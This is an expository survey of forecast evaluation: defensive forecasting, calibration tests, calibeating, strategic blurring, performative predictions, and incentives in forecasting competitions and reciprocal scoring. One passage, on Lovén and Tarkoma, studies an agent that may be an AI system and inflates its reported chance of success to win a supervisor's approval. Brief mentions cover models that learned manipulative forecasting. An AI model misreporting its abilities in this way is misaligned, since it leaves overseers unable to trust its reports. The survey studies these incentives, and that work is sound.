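The minimax proof shows that a method exists without saying what it is. Defensive forecasting supplies one. The tutorial by Perdomo and Recht begins with the modest goal that the average forecast should match the share of days that are rainy. Let p be a day's forecast, y its outcome, and S the sum of y − p over all the days so far. If S is positive, it has rained more often than the forecasts implied. One more day changes the square of S to

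(S + y − p)² = S² + 2S(y − p) + (y − p)².

The forecaster has to choose p before knowing y, but can still make sure that the cross term, 2S(y − p), is not positive:

- If S is positive, the forecaster says 100%, so y − p is either 0 or −1.
- If S is negative, the forecaster says 0%, so y − p is either 0 or 1.
- If S is zero, the cross term is zero whatever the forecast.

The square of the running error S then grows by at most (y − p)² each day, which is never more than 1. After T days, S² is at most T, so whatever the weather, the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by at most √T/T, or 1/√T. Over 10,000 days, this limit is one percentage point.

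The simplest version forecasts 0% on the first day and whenever S is zero. If the first day is rainy, S becomes 1 and the second forecast is 100%; if it is dry, S stays at 0 and the second forecast is 0%. After the second day, S equals the second outcome in either case. The same pattern repeats every day, so the rule always predicts that tomorrow will be like today. Since S is never more than 1, the average forecast over T days is within 1/T of the frequency of rain, which is better than the general guarantee.

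This is D's rule, and it works fairly well in a town where the weather usually persists. Here is how it does in a town where dry and rainy days alternate:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts average 40% and it rains on 50% of the days, so the average forecast is within 1/T, or 10 percentage points, of the actual frequency. Only the first forecast is right. After 1,000 days the average forecast is off by 0.1 percentage points, but the Brier score is 0.999, compared with 0.25 for someone who forecasts 50% every day.

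### Calibration at each forecast value

The rule matches only the overall mean. In the alternating town, it rains on almost all of the days forecast at 0% and on none of the days forecast at 100%. To be calibrated in the usual sense, the forecaster has to keep a separate tally of errors for each forecast value. The cross term becomes 2S(p)(y − p), where S(p) is the sum of past errors at p, so the choice of p now affects both factors.

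The method counts each error toward the forecast that was made and toward nearby forecasts, with a weight that falls smoothly with distance. Counting it only toward the exact number used would be pointless, because the forecaster could always pick a number that had no errors yet. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on ten days and 70% on another ten, and it rained on five days in each group. That is two more rainy days than expected at 30% and two fewer at 70%. The smoothed tally is positive near 30%, negative near 70% and exactly zero at 50%, so the next forecast is 50%, which makes the cross term zero whether or not it rains.

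In general, the forecaster says 100% if S(1) is zero or positive, and otherwise says 0% if S(0) is zero or negative. If neither condition holds, S(0) is positive and S(1) is negative. Because the weights change smoothly, S(p) is zero somewhere in between, and a computer can find that point by repeatedly halving the interval. The argument about squares then works as before, and the smoothed errors shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

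Vovk and colleagues explain the same step as a bet. S(p) is the amount a sceptic would stake on rain if the forecast p set the odds, and a negative amount is a bet against rain. The forecaster chooses the probability at which the sceptic does not want to bet either way. If the sceptic would bet on rain at any odds, the forecaster says 100%, and a bet on rain at those odds cannot make a profit. The sceptic therefore never makes money, whether or not it rains.

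They also tried the method on 3,000 outcomes. The first 1,000 were random with a 50% chance of each result, the next 1,000 were all 0s, and the last 1,000 were all 1s. On the random part, the method's forecasts were almost the same as a running average of past outcomes. When the 0s began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, while a running average would still have been about 25% after 1,000 of them. When the 1s began, its forecasts rose again but stayed near 50% for a while on the way up.

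These forecasts involve no randomness, so an opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% can still keep them from being calibrated in the strict sense. Against this opponent the forecasts approach 50%, with rain after those just below it and dry weather after those just above. An observer who can't tell 49.99% from 50.01% would see nothing wrong. Perdomo and Recht add random rounding to get calibration at exact values. If the permitted forecasts are multiples of 5%, a forecaster who arrives at 89% says 90% four times in five and 85% otherwise, which keeps the average at 89%. Rounding slows convergence, and with a suitable grid their bound on the errors shrinks in proportion to 1/T^(1/3) instead of 1/√T.

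A forecaster can follow this procedure without looking at the sky. To bring in other information, Vovk and colleagues keep separate tallies for different circumstances. In the town with persistent weather, a forecaster could keep one set of tallies for days after rain and another for days after dry weather. To keep all of them small, the forecaster would have to say about 80% after rain and about 20% after dry weather. An ignorant forecaster would then make about the same forecasts as A, provided someone had thought to record the previous day's weather.

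### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

If ignorant forecasters can make themselves calibrated, a calibration test cannot identify experts. One natural response is to make the test stricter by also checking calibration on selected days. Suppose the weather forever repeats a cycle of two dry days, then two rainy days. Someone who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated overall, on odd-numbered days and on even-numbered days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. Foster and Vohra call each way of selecting days a checking rule.

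Adding rules catches this forecaster, but not one who keeps a tally for every rule. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that for any countable list of checking rules, some forecasting method eventually passes every rule on every sequence. The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out. Passing that many rules would be an achievement, since nobody could do it in the alternating town without picking up the pattern. But the theorem shows that the test can't be used to find people who knew the pattern beforehand.

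Sandroni later proved a more general result about tests that end after a fixed number of days. Suppose that anyone who knows the true probabilities passes such a test at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can also pass at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence, by using a randomised method. The proof uses the same kind of game as before. If the opponent had to announce a plan for the weather, the forecaster could pass by reporting the probabilities in the plan, so by a minimax theorem the forecaster can do as well without the announcement. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and such a mixture satisfies the same conditions.

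A test that ignorant forecasters cannot pass must give up one of these conditions. It could require calibration on every conceivable checking rule, of which there are uncountably many. Foster and Vohra explain that forecasts meeting this standard eventually agree with future events, not only past ones, so the test would separate informed forecasters from ignorant ones. But nobody could complete the test in a finite time.

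The practical alternative is a test that sometimes fails people who know the true probabilities, such as a pass mark on the Brier score. If the pass mark is 0.20 and the chance of rain is 50% each day, even a forecaster who knows this can't expect to pass, because the best expected score is 0.25. Comparing forecasters who face the same events avoids this problem. Foster and Hart conclude that, because calibration can be manipulated, experts should be judged by the Brier score instead of a calibration test alone.

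### Optimising whatever the evaluator measures

Perdomo and Recht think that the evaluation defines what a good forecast is, so a forecaster should optimise for it. They do not consider defensive forecasting cheating, and if the test is too easy, they blame whoever set it. In their most extreme example, a forecaster must name, each day, a temperature that the next day has a 90% chance of staying below. Without looking at any temperature data, the forecaster can name an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth. The temperature will then stay below the stated number exactly 90% of the time.

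The same method produces useful forecasts when it is given a better target. Perdomo and Recht describe a version for someone who sees the forecasts of N experts each day. Over T days, it keeps the average Brier score within ln N/(2T) of the best expert's, which is about 0.001 for ten experts and 1,000 days. If A is one of the experts, a person who knows nothing about weather can use this method and soon score almost as well as A. The guarantee is of little use if none of the experts is any good, and Perdomo and Recht stress that no algorithm can ensure that the future will resemble the past.

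This is a good defence of the forecaster, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a forecaster has information still has to choose a measure that rewards it, because a capable forecaster may optimise a weaker measure perfectly and do nothing more.

### Calibeating

A forecaster who adopts one of the methods above for its calibration may lose information. If A stopped using yesterday's weather and only corrected past errors, A would stay calibrated but could end up no better informed than C. Foster and Hart therefore ask whether a forecaster can gain calibration without losing information.

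Their answer is a rule that needs only a rival's forecasts and the past outcomes. Each day, the forecaster looks up the earlier days when the rival gave the same forecast as today, and forecasts the frequency of rain on those days. Suppose the rival is D and the first five days on which D says 100% are rainy, rainy, dry, rainy and rainy. On the first of these days, the forecaster has no record to use and might say 50%. The next four forecasts are 100%, 100%, 67% and 75%, and the sixth time D says 100%, the forecaster says 80%. Over 3,000 days, the forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.161, compared with 0.20 for D and 0.16 for a perfectly recalibrated D.

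The forecaster has removed D's calibration error and kept D's information, with a small penalty for learning. The penalty arises because the forecaster uses the frequency so far, while a perfect correction would use the frequency over the whole record. For each number the rival uses, the total penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of days, so the daily average goes to zero. Foster and Hart prove that this holds for any sequence of outcomes and any rival with a limited set of forecasts, even if the weather and the rival's errors are unstable.

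In the alternating town, the rule that repeats yesterday's weather has a Brier score of 0.999 after 1,000 days. Calibeating its forecasts would give a score of about 0.002. The improvement is so large because the forecasts contain a lot of information, since rain almost always follows a forecast of 0% and never follows one of 100%.

A forecaster can also apply the rule to their own draft forecasts, which improves them if they are miscalibrated. The corrected forecasts may not be perfectly calibrated, because days with different drafts can end up with the same corrected number. Foster and Hart fix this by running a separate randomised calibration method for each number used in the drafts. They also extend calibeating to several rivals by grouping days by the rivals' combination of forecasts. But two rivals who each use ten numbers can produce up to 100 combinations, and the forecaster has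 to learn a frequency for each one.

The results so far concern the Brier score. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart examine which of them carry over to other proper scores. Calibration carries over, because if the calibration error in the Brier score goes to zero, so does the calibration error in every bounded proper score. Calibeating does not always carry over, as the comparison between A and the specialist showed. The simple rule still works for any proper score that changes gradually with the forecast, but it can fail for one that jumps.

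Suppose a rival gives the same forecast every day in the alternating town, so the forecaster just announces the frequency of rain so far. The score counts the days on which the forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, with 50% itself counting as a forecast of rain. If the first forecast is 50%, the forecast is 50% before each dry day and below 50% before each rainy day. The forecaster is therefore on the wrong side every day, while a constant forecast would be wrong on only half the days. The forecaster's Brier score still approaches 0.25, the score a constant forecast of 50% would earn.

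A stronger condition, which Foster and Hart call complete calibeating, works for every bounded proper score. The forecaster must be calibrated within each group of days that have the same pair of forecasts, the rival's and the forecaster's own. When the forecaster says 60%, for example, it should rain on 60% of those days whether the rival said 30% or 90%. The rival's forecast then adds nothing to the forecaster's, so a trader deciding whether to open a stall loses no money by ignoring the rival. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so an early running frequency of 0% or 100% could bring an infinite loss. Foster and Hart prevent this by adding a positive constant to the counts in each group.

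### Forecasting without feedback

These methods need outcomes to arrive between forecasts. Dawid drew the contrast with a weather forecaster who issues forecasts for every day of the coming year on 31 December and then retires. That forecaster can't use past errors to adjust later forecasts, and no choice of numbers can replace the missing feedback. Suppose someone has to answer 100 questions today about events in 2035, and the events will either all occur or all fail to occur. If the forecasts average 30%, they will be 70 percentage points too low on average if the events occur and 30 points too high if they don't. Whatever the average forecast, it will be off by at least 50 points in one of the two cases, and randomising doesn't change this.

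Good calibration is therefore harder to fake on a single batch of long-range questions than on a daily series. For instance, the AI models that Bosse and colleagues tested made their forecasts before anyone looked up the outcomes, so they could not have kept their calibration errors low by correcting earlier mistakes. They could still have relied on base rates or on habits learned from older questions.

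Ordinary recalibration corrects a forecaster's new forecasts using their record on earlier questions, so it can work without feedback on the current questions if they have such a record. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on forecasts that could be corrected this way. Between 1985 and 2005, optimists about markets and world politics gave a probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. Pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Reading the optimists' 65% as 15% would have greatly improved forecasts of the same kind. But most of those scenarios were dramatic, such as the Dow Jones index reaching 36,000, so the same correction might be badly wrong for the optimists' forecasts of ordinary economic growth.

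The relation between forecasts and outcomes can change even when the questions sound the same. Suppose someone studies 3,000 of D's forecasts and learns to read 100% as 80% and 0% as 20%. The climate then shifts, so that each day's weather matches the previous day's only 60% of the time. Over the next 3,000 days, the corrected forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every day. Someone who keeps updating the frequencies, as in calibeating, would score about 0.26, which is still worse than 0.25 because the frequencies include the old record and so stay too close to 80% and 20%.

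Calibeating's guarantee still holds in this example. Over all 6,000 days, the updated forecasts score 0.21, the same as the best fixed correction in hindsight, which replaces D's forecasts with 70% and 30%. The guarantee covers the whole record, so it does not ensure that the correction is right for the latest question.

Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting also works with only a fixed set of past cases. They run the method through the old cases in order, which produces a slightly different forecasting rule at each step, and then pick one of those rules at random for each new case. The guarantees carry over on average, but only if the old and new cases are independent draws from the same population.

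## Calibrated forecasts chosen for their effects

The forecasters in the previous section pass calibration tests despite knowing little. Well-informed forecasters can also pass while withholding some of what they know. They have a reason to withhold it if the effects of their forecasts matter more to them than accuracy.

### Blurring a forecast to influence a decision

Jain and Perchet model this as a repeated game. Each day an expert who knows the true probability announces a forecast, and a decision-maker who knows nothing about the weather checks the expert's record. As long as the calibration error stays within a tolerance that shrinks toward zero over time, the decision-maker believes the forecast and takes the best action for it. When the record fails this test, the decision-maker ignores the expert until the record passes again. The expert loses so much from being ignored that failing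 often is never worthwhile.

Their main lemma shows that the expert can pass the test only by reporting the truthful forecasts or blurring them, as B does. In the long run, the sets of forecasts that pass are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the truthful ones, which keep the same overall average but are less spread out. The lemma assumes that the process behind the weather doesn't change over time and that its long-run frequencies converge.

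B's forecasts are a contraction of A's, and the lemma explains why B says 60% on two in three of A's 80% days. Suppose B says 60% on a share s of the 80% days and on a share 1 − s of the 20% days. The two kinds of day are equally common, so it rains on 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) of the days when B says 60%. That equals 60% only if s is 2/3. B could not say 90% instead and stay calibrated, because s would have to be 7/6, and in general a calibrated expert can be less confident than the true probabilities warrant but not more.

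To see what an expert might gain, suppose the owner of the market square forecasts the weather and collects a fee whenever a trader opens a stall. The trader makes $40 on a dry day and loses $60 on a rainy one, so the trader opens if the chance of rain is 40% or less. If the owner is truthful, the trader opens only on the 1,500 days with a 20% chance of rain. But the owner can forecast 40% on all of those days and on half of the days with an 80% chance. It then rains on 900 of these 2,250 days, exactly 40%.

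| Owner's forecasts over 3,000 days | Days the stall opens | Trader's profit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful: 20% or 80% | 1,500 | $30,000 | 0.160 |
| Calibrated but blurred: 40% or 80% | 2,250 | $0 | 0.220 |
| Slightly miscalibrated: 40% or 80% | 2,500 | −$10,000 | 0.233 |
| Base rate: 50% | 0 | $0 | 0.250 |

The trader does no worse by believing the blurred forecasts than by staying at home, but the owner now gets all the benefit of their own knowledge.

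No calibrated strategy can do better for the owner than 2,250 days. Jain and Perchet prove this kind of limit by reducing the repeated game to a single round of Bayesian persuasion, a standard problem in economics. In that problem, a sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule responds to each message. The expert's best long-run payoff equals the sender's best payoff in that single round. Persuasion normally depends on the sender's ability to commit, but here the calibration test holds the expert to the rule, because an expert who abandoned it to exaggerate would start to fail the test. Tang, Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, achieve the same payoff for a sender who has to learn the probabilities from past data. They require only that forecasts be right on average across the cases in which the receiver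 takes the same action.

The third row of the table shows what happens if the test allows some error. The owner says 40% on 1,000 of the 80% days instead of 750, so it rains on 44% of the days with that forecast. The average calibration error is only 3.3 percentage points, but the trader now loses money. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) works out how a self-interested forecaster would best use such an allowance when its payoff depends only on the forecast. That forecaster's best forecasts are too low near the bottom of the scale, too high near the top and exactly right in between.

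An expert who doesn't know the probabilities can still pass the test by correcting past errors, but has less to gain. Jain and Perchet show that if the weather depends only on the last few days, in some unknown way, such an expert can secure roughly what the base-rate forecast would earn. The owner of the square would earn nothing from that forecast, because it is 50% and the trader never opens on a forecast of 50%. Knowing the probabilities is valuable to the owner because it lets them choose which days to merge.

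Their own application is the financial platform that keeps users on its pages by being vague. The market is in a good or a bad state and stays the same from one day to the next 95% of the time, so truthful forecasts of a good state would be 5% or 95%. Precise forecasts would reduce the time users spend on the platform but improve its reputation. For some weights on time and reputation, the best calibrated strategy is to say 15% or 85%, which the platform does by swapping the two forecasts one time in nine. The platform would prefer to say 0% or 100%, because extreme forecasts look impressive, but those forecasts would not be calibrated.

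An expert can still manipulate a decision-maker who learns from experience which action works best after each forecast instead of taking forecasts at face value. Such learners try to minimise regret, which is how much better they would have done with the best fixed action for each forecast. In one of Jain and Perchet's examples, the expert uses one label for days when the probability is 20% and another for days when it is 80%, then swaps the labels halfway through. The learner's averages still reflect the first half, so for most of the second half the learner chooses actions that suit the expert. The expert earns about 2.55 per day, while a calibrated strategy could earn at most 2 from a decision-maker who trusts the forecasts.

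### When a proper score deters blurring

Every blur worsens the Brier score, and B's worsens it by 0.08 a day. For calibrated forecasts, this penalty is the average squared difference between the truthful forecast and the announced one.

Whether the penalty deters blurring depends on what else the forecaster stands to gain or lose. For the owner of the square, each extra day of trading adds 0.24 to the total Brier score: 0.16 for saying 40% when the chance of rain is 80%, and 0.04 for each of the two 20% forecasts that must be raised to 40% to keep the record calibrated. If a sponsor docks the owner's pay by $100 times each day's Brier score, blurring costs the owner $24 per extra day. An owner who collects $10 per stall will forecast truthfully, but one who collects $30 will blur.

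Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes adding a payment that offsets the expert's stake in the decision. To set this payment, the sponsor has to know what each decision is worth to the expert. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a case in which such payments are unavailable. An agent, which could be an AI system, reports its chance of succeeding at a task and receives a Brier score, but it also wants permission to do the task. Its supervisor wants to approve only agents with at least a 40% chance of success.

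Suppose agents will accept an expected Brier score up to 0.09 worse in exchange for permission. If the supervisor approves every report of 40% or more, agents with a chance as low as 10% will say 40%, because that exaggeration worsens their expected score by 0.3², or 0.09. To approve only agents with at least a 40% chance, the supervisor should require a report of 70%. An agent with a 40% chance will be just willing to exaggerate that much, and one with a 39% chance won't. But everyone with a chance between 40% and 70% will then say 70%.

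Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, in their model, any approval rule that sorts the agents perfectly gives some of them a reason to misreport, so this conflict is unavoidable. The supervisor also needs to know how much the agent values permission relative to its score. If permission is worth more than 0.36 in this example, some agents with less than a 40% chance would say 100% to get it, and no cut-off works.

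### Forecasts that change the outcome

The owner of the square influences the trader but not the weather. A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of the event itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance does something instead of describing it.

Let g(p) be the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced p. A self-fulfilling forecast is a fixed point of g, meaning that g(p) = p, and g may have several. Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of a petrol shortage in a town each week. If the forecast is 10%, few drivers fill up early and the chance is 10%. If the forecast is 50%, enough drivers fill up early to raise the chance to 50%.

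Someone who said 10% every week would be calibrated, and so would someone who said 50% every week. But a calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who cares about the score should say 10%. Drivers would presumably prefer that too, but the score doesn't take their interests into account. If 95% were also a fixed point, its expected score would be 0.0475, and the forecaster would do best by saying 95%, which would make a shortage almost certain.

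Often the forecaster can do even better by not being calibrated at all. By the same algebra as before, the expected Brier score is

(p − g(p))² + g(p)(1 − g(p)).

At a fixed point the first term is zero, and a small change in p hardly raises it, but the resulting shift in g(p) can lower the second term by more. Suppose the only fixed point is 30%, and each 10-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by 2 points. The best-scoring forecast is then about 23%, but announcing it makes the true chance about 29%. The forecast is therefore more than 5 percentage points too low, for a gain of only about 0.003 in the score.

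Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem isn't specific to the Brier score. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which the only fixed point is not the best report. If the effect of the forecast varies smoothly and at random, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%. They illustrate fixed points with a newspaper's AI system that forecasts a bank run, where

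g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, although the bank is probably safe at 10% and probably doomed at 90%. The best expected score, 0.054, comes from forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the actual chance of a run 94.6%.

For a yes-or-no event scored with the Brier score, if the best forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, its error equals its distance from 50% multiplied by the slope of g at that point. The error is therefore small when the forecaster has little influence. In the 30% example, the slope is 0.2 and the best forecast is about 27 points below 50%, so the error is about 5 points.

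### Remedies for performative forecasts

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already found that strictly proper scores can encourage manipulation and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if someone can put a limit on the forecaster's influence, a suitable proper rule can make the error on a yes-or-no question as small as they like. But they also prove that any rule with this guarantee must vary its rewards for accuracy enormously across the probability scale. It might have to pay millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

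Alternatively, the forecaster can take the probabilities that followed its last forecast as given, announce those, and repeat, without considering how each possible forecast would alter the world. If this process converges, it converges to a fixed point, and the starting forecast determines which one. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that prices in a model prediction market end up near a fixed point when each trader is small. The price can still affect events. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that a market's price can become self-fulfilling when donors, journalists and politicians all treat it as common knowledge, and self-defeating when the favourite's supporters stay home because victory seems certain.

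A forecaster could also avoid the problem by giving a separate forecast for each possible response. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij consider a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can correctly give a 0% chance with distancing and a 100% chance without it.

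This gives forecasters a new reason to lie, because their forecasts determine which response anyone observes. Suppose one plan has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster sees the first plan chosen and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance sees the second plan chosen and expects a better score of 0.19. Nobody tries the first plan, so the false forecast is never tested. Over many such decisions, the forecaster's visible record would be perfectly calibrated at 25%, while the decision-maker would succeed half as often as they could have.

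Boeken and colleagues offer two ways out. The decision-maker can pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a proper score too small to make a worse plan attractive. This works if the decision-maker can measure success and knows roughly how far apart the plans are. The other way is to remove the reward for predictability. If n events follow the same forecast f and a share o of them occur, the Brier version of this score is

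(o − f)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1).

Its expected value is the squared error of the forecast alone, so the petrol forecasts of 10% and 50% both have an expected score of zero. It needs at least two outcomes for each plan that someone tries, so it can't be used for one-off events. It also removes the reward for information. If applied to the rain forecasts grouped by the number announced, it would give C the same score as A.

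*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) has two or more forecasters compete instead. Each receives their own proper score minus the average of their rivals' scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision-maker toward a predictable plan, because that plan is easier for every forecaster to predict. If one forecaster falsely says 20% for the better plan, a rival can give the true probability, 50%. A decision-maker who acts on the most favourable forecast for each plan will then choose the better plan, and the liar will do worse than the rival by 0.09. Hudson's proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, so it doesn't cover cases where they have different information. In small experiments, training models on this objective also removed manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

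### Prizes for first place

Hudson's forecasters want to beat their rivals by as much as possible, but in most contests a forecaster only needs to finish first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first thinks is 20% likely. By saying 95% instead, the first forecaster wins if the event happens, and so expects an 80% chance of the prize. The exaggeration worsens that forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.0225, but the contest uses scores only to decide who wins.

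In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. Landgraf modelled the games and rivals' likely forecasts, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that the title of superforecaster can create the same incentive as a cash prize, since the forecasting site Good Judgment Open awards it to the top 2% of people with more than 100 predictions. The incentive to gamble on surprising outcomes is stronger when there are fewer questions.

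Honesty may not be the best strategy in a forecasting competition even when there are many questions, though many organisers assume it is. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, and also prove that the best forecaster may gain by being too cautious. Suppose a forecaster knows that each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, while every rival says 50% throughout. If the forecaster is honest, a rival wins when more than 30% of the events go the less likely way. If the forecaster says 30% and 70% instead, a rival needs more than 40%. The caution worsens the expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13 but makes a rival less likely to win.

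The distortion is large, but the incentive for it can be very weak. With 32 questions, the forecaster in this example would lose less than one contest in a thousand by being honest. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly truthful if both think they can win and neither can predict the other's forecasts well. An organiser who knows how a contestant distorts forecasts can often correct them, for example by reading the cautious forecaster's 70% as 90%.

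Changing the scoring rule won't solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. They instead choose the winner by lottery. Each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of winning, which then rises or falls by 1/n times the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. The scores are 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. In the example with honest forecasts of 80% and 90%, the first contestant's chance is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. Honesty maximises a contestant's expected chance of winning because that chance rises linearly with their own score, which is proper.

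But luck plays a large part in who wins. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning a single lottery. Witkowski and colleagues therefore suggest holding a lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster is almost certain to win given enough events, but the number needed can be very large. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that it grows slightly faster than the number of contestants, whereas in an ordinary contest among honest forecasters it grows only with the logarithm of that number. Another design, which adds random noise when choosing the winner, needs far fewer events but makes contestants only approximately honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no major contest that has used either design, and think that organisers dislike leaving the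 result to chance.

Srinivasan and colleagues' own method, which uses no lottery, finds for each contestant and question the way of combining the other contestants' forecasts that best fits the outcomes of the other questions. It then scores the contestant by the squared distance from that combined forecast instead of from the outcome. Someone who says 6% for an event with a 5% chance might be compared with a combined forecast of 4%, and so would lose little even if the event happened. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted how contestants would do on new questions better than ordinary scores did. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when a contest scores forecasts against the true probabilities, but they have no such proof for the combined forecast. A contestant who expects the others to share a mistake may do better by repeating it.

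## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts when no outcome is known

All the scores described so far need outcomes, and even Srinivasan and colleagues' method needs those of other questions. But some questions resolve long after anyone needs the answer, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Others depend on a condition that is never met, such as how many Americans would have died of Covid-19 if the government had closed every university. Sometimes nobody finds out the answer, as when no one repeats a study to check its finding. A sponsor who wants good forecasts on such questions can compare each forecast with other people's forecasts, or with the same forecaster's answers to related questions.

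### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each person's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* put it, is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

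Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can coordinate on more than one answer, however. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these wins if all three choose it, and nobody can gain by departing from it alone. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always does the modelling, and expect everyone who does it to reach the same answer. Then only 500 million can win, and a large enough prize makes the work worthwhile.

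The argument is weaker when forecasters know different things. In one model by Karger and colleagues, each forecaster receives an independent, unbiased estimate of the true number. That estimate is the forecaster's best guess both of the truth and of what the others will say on average, so the forecaster reports it. But the model assumes that forecasters start with no shared expectation about the answer. If they have one, payment for agreement draws their reports toward it. Karger and colleagues cite Waggoner and Chen's earlier result that such payments elicit what forecasters know in common.

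In the rainy town, suppose two forecasters each rely on a different neighbour who, like the earlier one, is right about yesterday's weather two times in three, so their honest forecasts are 60% or 40%. If one of them hears that it rained, the chance that the other heard the same is 5/9, so the other's honest forecast will average 51.1%. A forecaster rewarded for being close to the other should therefore say 51.1%, not 60%. If both reason this way, each should then say 50.1%, and further rounds of the same reasoning bring both to 50%, the base rate. If both had seen yesterday's weather for themselves, each could safely say 80% after rain.

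To address this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so someone who has read it can safely use it in a forecast. The researchers also suggest hiding who is on which team to prevent collusion.

They tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve at the end of the month, including ones about the oil price, the temperature in New York and new Covid-19 cases in India. About a third of the 1,284 online participants competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. Another third competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, and the rest knew the prizes would go to people at random. The table gives each group's median error (lower is better), in standard deviations from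 the average of the random-prize group.

| Group | Error of central forecasts | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes, and clearly better than random prizes. It did somewhat worse when participants had to describe their whole range of uncertainty (p = 0.03). The participants were trying to match a panel known for its accuracy, so they had more reason to aim at the truth than if they had been predicting one another.

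A second study did have forecasters predict one another's forecasts. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated US deaths from Covid-19, with and without each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The questions specified that the government would impose each policy immediately. Without that condition, a forecaster might expect more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

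The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, but this agreement did not make their forecasts accurate. Their pooled median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by late September. Anyone who foresaw the actual numbers would probably have lost prize money by reporting them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, with an average difference of 15%.

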